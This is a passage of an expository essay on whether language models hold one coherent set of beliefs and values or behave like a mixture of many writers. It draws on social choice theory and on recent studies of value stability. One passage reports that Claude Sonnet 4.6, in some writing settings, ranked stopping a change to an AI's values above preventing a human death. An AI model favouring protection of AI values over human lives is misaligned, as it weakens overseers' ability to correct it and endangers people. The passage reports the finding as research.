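A model can get the proportions right on every question and still produce people who could not exist. In the example of the street with five neighbours, if someone drew the number of children and the working hours separately, both would have the right proportions, but some of the resulting people would have neither children nor a job.

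Kumagae and Kaneko tested for this problem in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). They had six chat models answer 100 questions as Americans with a given age, sex and other attributes. For each real respondent, they compared the distance to the most similar generated respondent with the distance to the most similar other human. A score of 1 means the generated respondents cover the real ones as well as a second human sample would, and higher scores are worse.

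| How the respondents were generated | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six chat models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human proportions | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| A statistical model that also includes links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In these main tests, the chat models did worse than a method that ignores all links between answers. The comparison favours the two simple methods, which had access to the human answers they were scored against. Still, a language model that produced realistic individuals should score close to 1 without that help.

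There is less evidence of this kind about base models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had their models fill in whole census questionnaires, with each model able to see its earlier answers. A classifier could tell these from real questionnaires more than 90% of the time, but the answer options were labeled with letters, so the format may again partly explain the result. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that when Moon and colleagues gave base models long life stories to answer from in 2024, the correlations between answers still didn't match people's.

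Kang and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about base models, report that personality traits correlate more strongly with one another in simulated people than in real people. As a result, one trait of a simulated person predicts the others too well. Simulated people also tend to know too much, because it is hard to make a model write as someone who has never learned a fact or who uses a wrong method to solve a problem.

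A base model comes closest to sampling people at random, rather than behaving like the average person or the most common kind of person. It does this well for the next message in a conversation but only roughly for opinions. Nobody has yet shown that the people it produces have realistic combinations of traits. Even if they do, they would be typical of the training text, where bloggers and journalists have a much larger share than in any country's population.

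## Why many writers' beliefs and values do not add up to one set

If a base model works roughly like a random draw of writers, each conversation can have a speaker with definite opinions, but those opinions may differ between conversations. If the writers of the training text disagree, training fits the model to all of them, and nothing in training combines their views into one set, then nothing guarantees that the model has a single coherent set of beliefs or values. A coherent set is one in which beliefs don't contradict one another and preferences don't form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. People nevertheless ask what a model itself believes or wants, as though one set of opinions lay behind all its conversations.

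Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make a version of this argument in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts". The argument does not rule out that a model could end up with a coherent set of beliefs and values for some other reason, just as the members of a real parliament sometimes agree.

### Whether the premises hold

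People in the Moral Machine experiment disagreed about whom a runaway car should hit. Chawla and colleagues used a statistical model to split their answers into three rankings of whom to spare. A ranking that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons. One that protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, accounted for 26%, and a third ranking accounted for the other 15%.

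Training pushes the model to fit all the writers, but the penalty for ignoring a view shrinks as the view gets rarer. A network of limited size may therefore never learn a view that appears in only a few documents.

A base model combines its writers in one sense, because its forecast of the next word is a weighted average of the forecasts for each writer. But training doesn't require the model's answers to different questions, in different documents, to be consistent enough that one person could give them all.

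### Three rankings that form a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. Suppose writers rank three cities as places to live. A third of them rank Athens first, then Berlin, then Cairo. Another third rank Berlin first, then Cairo, then Athens, and the remaining third rank Cairo first, then Athens, then Berlin.

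| Ranking | Athens or Berlin? | Berlin or Cairo? | Cairo or Athens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens, Berlin, Cairo | Athens | Berlin | Athens |
| Berlin, Cairo, Athens | Berlin | Berlin | Cairo |
| Cairo, Athens, Berlin | Athens | Cairo | Cairo |
| Commonest answer | Athens | Berlin | Cairo |

Two thirds of the writers prefer Athens to Berlin, two thirds prefer Berlin to Cairo, and two thirds prefer Cairo to Athens. The most common answers form a cycle, although no individual writer's preferences do.

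If a model is a perfect mixture of these writers and someone asks it each question in a new conversation, its answers can form the same circle. At temperature 0, it always gives the most common answer, so the three answers form the circle every time. At temperature 1, it gives the most common answer to each question with probability two thirds. It gives all three most common answers 8 times in 27 and the opposite circle once in 27, so a third of all sets of three answers are circular.

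If the three questions come up in a single conversation, there is never a circle. Suppose the model's first answer is that it prefers Athens to Berlin. The ranking that starts with Berlin no longer fits, and the other two are equally likely. The answer about Berlin and Cairo then settles which of the two is left, and the model follows that ranking on the last question. If its first answer is Berlin instead, only one ranking fits from then on. (Real models can fall well short of this ideal: most of the 12 models that Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, tested for this chose less consistently between gambles when they could see their earlier choices.)

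One person can produce the same pattern over time. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time lets her choose between two of three meeting places. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. So circular totals are not evidence that any character the model plays has circular preferences.

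Some patterns can't come from consistent rankings, however one mixes them. If 90% of choices favour A over B and 90% favour B over C, at most 10% of the rankings put B above A and at most 10% put C above B. At least 80% therefore put A above B and B above C, and all of these put A above C. As a formula,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

A model that chose A over C only 70% of the time would break this rule. Disagreement among writers with consistent rankings couldn't explain that result, so it would need another explanation, such as sensitivity to wording.

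Developers often combine people's preferences in post-training, and these can form a circle too. Developers ask people which of two replies is better and train a reward model, which scores each reply, to match their answers. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that if the majority prefers reply 1 to reply 2, reply 2 to reply 3 and reply 3 to reply 1, no set of scores can match all three preferences. Scores always produce a ranking, so they must contradict at least one majority. The premise that nothing combines the writers' views is therefore true of base models but only partly true of assistants. Even for assistants, a consistent ranking of replies doesn't guarantee that the model trained on it has consistent values.

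### Arrow's theorem

A better rule than majority voting might seem to be the answer. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options has all of the following properties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
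- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The order of two options in the combined ranking depends only on how people order those two.

A points system shows what can happen without the last property. Each writer gives two points to their favourite city and one to their second choice. In the example, all three cities get the same number of points, so the result is a tie instead of a circle. Now suppose the writers who ranked Athens first and Berlin second swap those two. Counting each group as one writer, Berlin now has four points, Cairo three and Athens two. Cairo has moved ahead of Athens, although no writer changed which of those two they ranked higher.

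Many people would accept that drawback, and this property is the most disputed of the five. The rules Arrow studied also ignore how strongly people feel. He thought no one could meaningfully compare the strength of different people's preferences, but rules that let people grade the options can avoid his result.

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a language model with coherent values, but it shows that combining many people's values doesn't automatically produce them, because any method of combining them must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. A strict mixture has no single ranking, since a different writer's values may determine the response in each conversation.

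### Judges who contradict themselves as a group

The same problem affects beliefs. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a court that has to hold a defendant liable if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant broke it (q), so liability amounts to "p and q".

| | Valid contract (p)? | Breach (q)? | Liable (p and q)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
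| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both parts of the case and rejects what follows from them. The conflict is worse in another of their examples, where three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the cost is bearable. Yet all three reject the plan, because each disagrees with a different one of these points.

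List and Pettit prove that no rule, including majority voting, can turn every possible combination of consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent set if it treats all people alike and all questions alike. A court can avoid inconsistency by treating the questions differently, for example by voting only on the contract and the breach and deriving the verdict from those votes. It would then find the defendant liable even though two of its three judges disagree.

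Treating people differently also works if one person's judgements always prevail. Some writers count for more in a language model's training text because they wrote more of it, but unequal shares alone don't solve the problem. If judge 3 wrote 40% of the text and the other two wrote 30% each, "yes" would still win on the contract and on the breach with 70%, and "no" would win on liability with 60%.

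### A share of writers is not a degree of confidence

The judges' answers become contradictory only when someone combines them into majority verdicts. An equally weighted mixture of the three judges answers "yes" about the contract in 67% of fresh conversations, about the breach in 67% and about liability in 33%. These probabilities are consistent, since two events can each have a 67% chance of happening and a 33% chance of happening together. The model could therefore be described as having one coherent set of beliefs, in which it is 67% confident that the contract was valid.

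But the 67% is a forecast of what a judge will say. Suppose, for example, that 60 writers are certain that a bridge is safe and 40 are certain that it isn't. A model trained on their yes-or-no answers gives "yes" a probability of 60%, although none of the writers is 60% confident. If all 100 writers were instead 60% confident that the bridge is safe, they would presumably all answer "yes", because that is more likely to be right, and a model trained on their answers would give "yes" a probability of 100%.

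The two quantities also change for different reasons. An engineer's report should change the mind of someone who is 60% confident. The model's forecast depends on who seems to be writing, as with Andreas's encyclopedia, so it can change when the writer mentions distrusting engineers, even though that has no bearing on the bridge.

List and Pettit distinguish judgements, which are either made or not, from degrees of confidence, and their theorem covers only judgements. The share of writers who assert a claim can still be useful evidence if the writers know the subject, but 60% of writers asserting it does not by itself mean that it is 60% likely to be true.

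### Two people who agree for opposite reasons

Even if a model somehow contained the average of everyone's confidence and values, this average person could still reject things that everyone wants. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) gives the example of two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Each is 85% confident that he would win, and each values not fighting at 0. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to him. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so it is worth 0.85 to him, and both want to fight.

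Their average belief is that each man has a 50% chance of winning. Their average values are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second man wins. A person with these average beliefs and values would expect the duel to be worth −0.75 and would refuse to fight.

No method of combining many writers' beliefs and values into one set works in general. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, asked when one rational agent, with a single set of probabilities and a single set of values, can respect every preference that all members of a group share. Under some technical conditions, the agent can meet a weak version of this requirement only by copying one member of the group, and cannot meet a stronger version. Mongin explains in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the exception is a group whose members have identical beliefs or identical values.

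One reply is that some unanimous preferences don't deserve respect. The gentlemen, for example, agree only because each expects the other to lose. Mongin discusses this objection as "spurious unanimity" in an article written in 1997 and first published in 2016. If we don't have to respect such agreements, we can average beliefs and values separately. However, Dietrich shows that an agent with averaged beliefs responds wrongly to new information. In his example, the averaged beliefs are 50% that the first man is stronger, 10% that the second man is stronger and 40% that the second man has a better weapon. If the two men learn that there is no better weapon, the averaged belief that the first man is stronger should rise to 50/60, or 83%. But if each man updates his own beliefs and we then average them, the result is 72%.

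A mixture avoids this error because its weights change too. The first man had given the news a probability of 90% and the second only 30%, so equal weights become 75% and 25%. With these weights, the average of the updated beliefs is 83%, as it should be. (Dietrich's criticism applies to weights that are fixed or depend only on the two men's current preferences, whereas these depend on how well each man predicted the news.)

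A mixture of the two gentlemen would also choose the duel every time, since either man would. An agent with their average beliefs and average values would decline it. So a mixture can make coherent forecasts and still not act like an agent with the averaged beliefs and values.

### What survives mixing

Suppose every writer has less than a 1% chance of threatening the reader in a given context. The mixture's chance is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. It is therefore also below 1%, whatever the weights are.

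The same reasoning applies to anything within a single text. If no writer contradicts themselves within a document, a strict mixture doesn't either, so the circle of cities can't appear in one conversation.

Properties that involve several texts at once may be lost when many writers are mixed. Each writer may rank cities the same way in everything they write, but the mixture's ranking changes between conversations, and its most common answers may form a circle, with city A above B, B above C and C above A. Honesty can fail in a similar way. If honest writers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, the mixture outputs "safe" in some conversations and "unsafe" in others. Each answer would be sincere from the writer who would have given it, but nobody with consistent beliefs could sincerely give both.

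The 1% limit depends on every writer meeting it. If one writer in 50 makes threats half the time, that writer alone adds one percentage point to the mixture's chance of a threat. If something in the context raises that writer's weight to 90%, the chance is at least 45%. A limit that holds on average over ordinary contexts therefore gives little protection in a context that makes that writer more likely. Even an act with a 1% chance in each conversation is almost certain to occur at least once in a thousand conversations, although the same is true of a single person.

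A trained model also only approximates a mixture. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) studies a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the person it is imitating what to do. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with that person in charge the whole time, there is a limit on how likely the learner makes it. The proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model, which has nobody to ask when it generates text. Such a model may also blend several writers into one speaker, and a limit that holds for every writer needn't hold for a blend.

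### How much the disagreement matters

The best objection to the argument is that human values overlap a great deal. Wide agreement does prevent circular majority preferences. Suppose more than two thirds of writers agree on each pair of options, and these majorities prefer A to B and B to C. More than a third of writers must then hold both preferences, and they all prefer A to C. That leaves fewer than two thirds who could prefer C to A, so the majority must prefer A to C. The most common answers therefore always form a consistent ranking.

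Weaker agreement can also make the most common answers coherent, because writers who share one complete ranking win every vote if they are more than half of the total. In a strict mixture of the three Moral Machine rankings, the ranking with a 59% share would determine the most common answer to every question, as long as writers followed their rankings exactly. However, 41% of individual conversations would still follow one of the other two rankings.

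Disagreement can also have a simple structure. If the cities differ only in how hot they are and everyone prefers cities close to their own ideal temperature, nobody ranks the middle city last. The circular example doesn't fit this pattern, and Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* that no other ordering of the cities would make it fit. Whichever city is in the middle, a third of the writers rank it last. List and Pettit describe a similar condition for beliefs. If people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, those who say "yes" are all on one side of those who say "no", the majority's views are consistent. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are those of the person in the middle. To the extent that political opinions follow a single left–right line, a pooled crowd resembles a real person.

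Majority beliefs can contradict each other even if each person disagrees with the majority on only a minority of questions, because different people can dissent on different questions. If ten writers each reject a different one of ten claims, every claim has 90% support, but all ten writers reject the statement that all ten claims are true. List and Pettit give a general threshold: with k propositions, accepting only those with support above (k − 1)/k always avoids contradictions. The threshold is two thirds for three propositions but 91% for the eleven in this example (the ten claims and the statement that all of them are true). Real dissent is probably spread less evenly, but people also hold far more than eleven beliefs, which raises the threshold.

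A third objection is that a network with limited capacity probably does better storing one shared account of the world, and how particular writers depart from it, than storing each writer's beliefs separately. Nearly all writers agree that Paris is in France and that water flows downhill, so separate records would mostly repeat each other. Representing the truth makes even a liar's next sentence easier to predict. A base model may therefore contain a fairly coherent picture of the facts, whether or not the speaker it is currently simulating reports it.

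This objection is much less convincing for values. A compact description of the rankings that put children first and those that put status first would help a model predict both kinds of writer, but it wouldn't favour either ranking. Still, Gemma 4 31B, one of seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested on the Moral Machine dilemmas, followed a single ranking, which resembled the one behind 59% of the human comparisons. Chawla and colleagues describe this as successful alignment, so the single ranking may come from post-training rather than from how the network stores many writers' views.

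## How steady models' values are across contexts, compared with people's

Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but those dilemmas all came in the same format. The model might rank people differently while drafting a news report or after a long chat about chess. People's behaviour also changes with their surroundings, so a model whose values changed with the surrounding text would not necessarily be a crowd or no one. That depends on how much the model changes compared with a person, and in what way.

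### How consistent people are

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued in *Personality and Assessment* that broad personality traits are a poor guide to what people do. In the research he reviewed, the correlation between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceeded 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of 1 would mean that people ranked in the same order for talkativeness at work and at parties, while 0 would mean that knowing how much they talk at work wouldn't help predict how much they talk at parties.

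David Funder and Daniel Ozer replied that situations predict behaviour no better. The effects in well-known experiments on the power of situations, such as Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, are also about 0.4 on the same scale. Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person. When he averaged people's behaviour over many occasions, it was much more consistent.

A short calculation shows why averaging helps so much. Suppose the correlation between any two occasions is 0.3, and everything else that affects behaviour changes independently from one occasion to the next. The correlation between the average of k occasions and the average of k other occasions is then

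0.3k / (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

which is 0.81 for ten occasions and 0.93 for thirty. So it can be hard to predict whether someone will be cheerful on Tuesday afternoon, but easy to predict whether they will be more cheerful than their colleagues over a whole month.

William Fleeson combined the two sides of the debate by treating a trait as a distribution. A person's behaviour varies widely around a stable average. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that differences between people account for only 18–33% of the variance in momentary behaviour related to the five main personality traits. The rest is variation within the same person. *How Stable, Really?* reports that people's traits are moderately consistent over longer periods, and more so as they get older.

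Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that some of this variation follows a stable pattern. One person may be quiet in meetings and outspoken at lunch, week after week, while a colleague is the reverse. They could be equally outspoken on average, but anyone who knew them both could tell them apart. Behaving differently in different situations can therefore be part of someone's character rather than a sign that they lack one.

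### Rank-order stability

Psychologists often measure consistency by rank-order stability. They rank a group of people by how much they value something, such as tradition, do the same again later, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If everyone comes to value tradition less by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the stability is perfect. Ipsative stability is the correlation between one person's rankings of their own values on two occasions.

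Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, applied both measures to 21 models, but across conversation topics instead of over time. Each model had a short conversation about grammar, chess, history, a joke or a poem with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. It then answered a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. To measure rank-order stability, the researchers told the model to play 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction, or 50 real people, and checked whether these characters kept their order from one topic to the next. To measure ipsative stability, they gave the model no character to play.

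| | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the steadiest model | 0.43 (fictional), 0.50 (real) | 0.84 |
| Qwen-72B, a base model | 0.24 (fictional), 0.46 (real) | 0.73 |

Every model's characters changed rank in their values more than people did, although the people had years in which to change and only the topic of conversation changed for the models. Kovač and colleagues therefore consider the comparison generous to the models. It is also harsh in one respect, because a person filling in a questionnaire can remember their earlier answers and stay consistent with them, while the models answered each question in a separate copy of the conversation, without seeing their other answers.

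The characters' values also became more alike as the conversations went on. Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. So Mixtral could start out as many different characters but couldn't keep them distinct for long, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to be one particular assistant.

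High ipsative stability, meaning that a model ranks its values in a similar order across contexts, is weaker evidence of a single character than it seems. Most people presumably rank kindness above power, so two strangers' rankings would also correlate somewhat. A model that imitated a different person in each conversation would therefore still score above zero.

The models' stated values only weakly predicted what their characters did. In one role-play, a character met a beggar and chose how many coins to give. Characters who scored higher on benevolence gave more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 even for the steadiest model. Mischel had found similarly low correlations between people's traits and their behaviour.

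### One set of values, fitted to many choices

The best-known case for steady values in models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested whether the choices of 23 models between them could come from one scale of values. A number on such a scale is a utility, and a higher utility means a more desirable outcome. They proceeded as follows:

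1. They showed the model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted replies. They asked ten times in each order, usually at temperature 1, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.
2. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little each time the model considers it, following a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ².
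3. They searched for the means and variances that best reproduced the model's choices.
4. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. After each round, their software selected new pairs with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far, and then repeated the fit.
5. They checked whether the fitted utilities predicted choices that they had left out of the fit.

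Under these assumptions, the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1. The model should then choose the best over the middle one 76% of the time, the middle one over the worst 76% of the time, and the best over the worst 92% of the time. If it chose the best over the worst only 60% of the time, no utilities with these variances would fit all three results.

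A utility function fit the choices of more capable models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), compared with 25% when choices are made by coin flip. The larger models also valued a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. When they answered open-ended questions, they named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have developed value systems of their own.

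However, the same formula also describes a crowd in which each answer comes from a different person, as long as people's utilities vary independently around a shared average, so a good fit doesn't show that one set of values lies behind the choices. The larger models were more decisive and chose the same outcome nearly every time, which counts against a crowd, because people who disagreed would have produced split results. But people would agree on many of the pairs anyway, since hardly anyone would choose an asteroid strike over a kayak.

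The fitted utilities also depend on which character is answering. When the researchers had a model answer as various US politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. So the fitted utilities for an ordinary chat model may describe the assistant it plays by default rather than everything the model can produce.

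They calculated exchange rates from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives in different countries. Their finding that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life was particularly disputed.

### Noise, wording and context

A model's answers can be inconsistent in three ways. If a model is asked several times whether it would rather save 100 elephants or prevent one person's death, its answer might vary randomly, even when the text in its context is exactly the same. Its answer might depend on irrelevant details of the wording, such as a typo or the order of the options. Or it might change systematically with the context, so that the model regularly chooses the elephants when writing a video script and the person when writing a news article.

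| Source of the change | What a strict mixture of writers predicts | Whether people show it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Different answers in fresh conversations, but answers that go together within each one | Yes |
| Irrelevant wording | No change, unless the wording is evidence about the writer | Yes, for some kinds of wording |
| Context | A shift towards the views of people who write that kind of text | Yes |

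If the answers within one conversation vary independently of each other, a mixture can't explain the noise. It also doesn't explain why an answer would depend on whether an option comes first or second. Of these kinds of variation, a mixture predicts only orderly change with context, and people change that way too.

Random noise seems to have little effect on models' average values. When Mazeika's group changed the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the mean utilities stayed nearly identical, with correlations above 0.99. Individual answers can be much less steady. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose emojis for tweets, five times per tweet. The answers varied for more than half of the tweets, even at a temperature of only 0.2. Choosing an emoji reveals little about values, but Epstein described the same pattern in people,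 whose behavior is steadier on average than in single acts.

### Changes in wording

A model's answers to opinion questions can change with how the questions are presented. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five chat models 180 opinion questions at temperature 0, which removes most of the random variation in answers. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often moved a model's average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Country averages are presumably much closer together than individual people's answers, so these shifts may be small compared with the differences between people.

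In a second experiment, the same models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in tone, for example by stressing long-term or short-term goals. When the models had to give reasons before their rating, their average preference between those two tones shifted by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. This change is harder to classify because giving reasons may change a person's judgement too.

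Mazeika's group had made similar checks and found the opposite. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options and put the questions after long stretches of computer code. The fitted utilities in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still correlated strongly across these versions. Both results can be right, because when outcomes range from a gift of $10 to a global catastrophe, the overall correlation stays high even if many similar outcomes swap ranks. Mazeika's group also averaged over both orders of the options, which cancels any tendency to choose "A". They interpret always choosing "A" as indifference that the model has no other way to express.

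Khan and colleagues raised the same possibility to challenge the finding about American and Japanese lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. On a four-point scale without that option, it favoured some countries over others.

This shows that forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference, but that probably doesn't explain the whole result. Khan's group averaged ratings instead of recalculating the exchange rates. The original questions often involved different numbers of lives, so a model that cared equally about everyone could have chosen the larger number. A person might also sincerely say that all lives are equal and still favour some countries when forced to choose.

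In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, such as a recession ranging from very deep to very mild. They had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers a mild recession to some other event, it should also prefer an even milder one to that event, so its rate of choosing the recession should never fall as the recession gets milder.

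On average, only 59.5% of the series of seven met this standard. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models could still identify which versions were better, choosing the better of two versions of the same outcome in 97% of direct comparisons.

The test is strict because a single dip anywhere in the series counts as a failure. Even if each of the six steps independently had a 92% chance of going the right way, only about 60% of the series would pass. The choices therefore followed the severity of the outcomes fairly closely, which Ajayi and colleagues confirm with other measures. However, a model that ignores severity and always gives the same answer also passes.

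In their results, larger models weren't always more coherent. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54% for the larger Mini and 41% for the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning raised these rates to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%.

The pass rate also depended on the subject. For models without reasoning, it was 68% for outcomes about life and species but 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi's group suggest that the models reproduce disagreement in their training text. This would fit a model that behaves like a mixture of writers, but the 38% comes from only three of the 100 series.

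### Changes in the task

The clearest evidence about context comes from Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. The models made each choice either in answer to a bare question or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. The researchers didn't tell the models to play a different character, and gave them up to 768 tokens to reason before choosing.

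Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose between 50 outcomes concerning human lives, money, animals, AI systems and world events, and fitted utilities separately for each writing task. The order of the outcomes stayed almost the same, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two of the tasks. Outcomes about animals and human lives moved most, and outcomes about world events moved least.

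Some of these changes concern choices that matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

They also calculated how many times more a model valued one outcome than another, and how much this ratio varied across the five settings. The largest ratio was typically 2.47 times the smallest. (This is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 to 3.68.) For example, a model that valued preventing a death twice as highly as a sum of money in one setting might value it almost five times as highly in another.

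This figure somewhat overstates the typical change, because the largest of five estimates is always higher than the smallest, even if they differ only through noise. The typical change between two settings was a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become erratic when one of the utilities is near zero, which may explain why one pair of outcomes in twenty showed a change of more than 38-fold on average. These ratios compare utilities, whereas Mazeika's exchange rates compare numbers of lives, so the two are not directly comparable.

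In another experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Changing the context, in this case the writing task, produced a significant difference in 37% of Llama 3.3 70B's comparisons. Rephrasing the question did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, which is about the rate expected by chance at the significance threshold used.

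The effect of context was also consistent across models. Relative to their own averages, all five favoured poorer countries more when writing a video script and richer countries more when answering the bare question. This agreement would be unlikely if context only added noise. The bare question also influences the answers, so it is not a neutral measure of what a model values.

### A person, a crowd or a good writer

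If a model were a mixture of writers, its choices should change in an orderly way with context, but a single person's choices could too. A journalist who also makes videos would presumably choose different examples for her articles and her videos, even if she cared about the same things in both. Trhlik's group concede that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants. They also didn't give the same tasks to people, so it is unclear whether the models changed more than a person would.

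If a model behaves like a mixture of writers, its choices in a Reddit post should move towards those of actual Reddit users. Reddit posts did produce the most distinctive results, with shifts 39% larger than those between other settings. But confirming that the shifts were in the predicted direction would require comparing the model's choices with Reddit users' opinions.

The overall spread of a model's answers is evidence that at least some assistants don't behave like a crowd. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 questions to each of 106 models across 625 scenarios, and compared the values in the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. For 11 of the 21 models they examined most closely, the answers varied less than those of any national group. A crowd of writers from many countries should vary at least as much as the population of one country. A single person answering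 in 625 scenarios would probably vary less than a whole nation, so these models are more like one character in this respect.

However, the amount of spread differs a great deal between models. On the study's measure, GPT-4.1 scored 0.08 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48. A narrow set of answers also may not resemble any real person's, and most of the models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other.

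### What base models do

Almost all of these results come from post-trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. Post-training may have caused an assistant's narrow spread, and it may have reduced changes with context that were much larger in the base model.

The few direct comparisons suggest that base models are less steady than tuned ones. In the study by Kovač's group, every tuned model had higher ipsative stability than its base version. Llama 2 70B scored 0.17 before tuning and 0.47 after. But not every base model was unsteady, since Qwen-72B scored 0.73 without tuning.

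Ajayi's group tested one base model, GLM-4.5 Base. Only 10% of its series passed, compared with 80% for the post-trained version without reasoning. The gap is probably misleading. The researchers used the base model's exact probabilities for the two answers, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. The other models usually gave the same answer in nearly every trial, which hides small dips. On a measure of how closely each series follows a rising curve, where 1 is perfect, the base model scored 0.964 and the post-trained version 0.957.

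Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred which of 301 values each model favoured, first from its short decisions and then from longer answers in which it had to put its most important arguments first. In the base models, the two sets of values correlated only very weakly, and post-training improved the match modestly.

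A mixture of writers doesn't by itself predict this result, though the result looks like support for one. Averaged over more than a thousand dilemmas, the writers' values should be much the same in short and long answers, unless different kinds of people write them. They may, since a one-word answer to a dilemma suggests a quiz and a list of arguments suggests an essay. The base models may also have failed to follow the instruction to put the most important argument first. A better test would have base models continue ordinary forum posts, news reports and essays, and compare the values in each with those of the people who write that kind of text.

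## When pooling many writers beats the best of them

When a question has a right answer and writers make different mistakes, the right answer may still be the most common one, even if each writer is often wrong. A model that always gave the most common answer could then be right more often than any writer it learned from, but a model that copied a writer picked at random each time could not.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

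Condorcet, who showed that majority preferences can form a circle, also published a more encouraging result in 1785. Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

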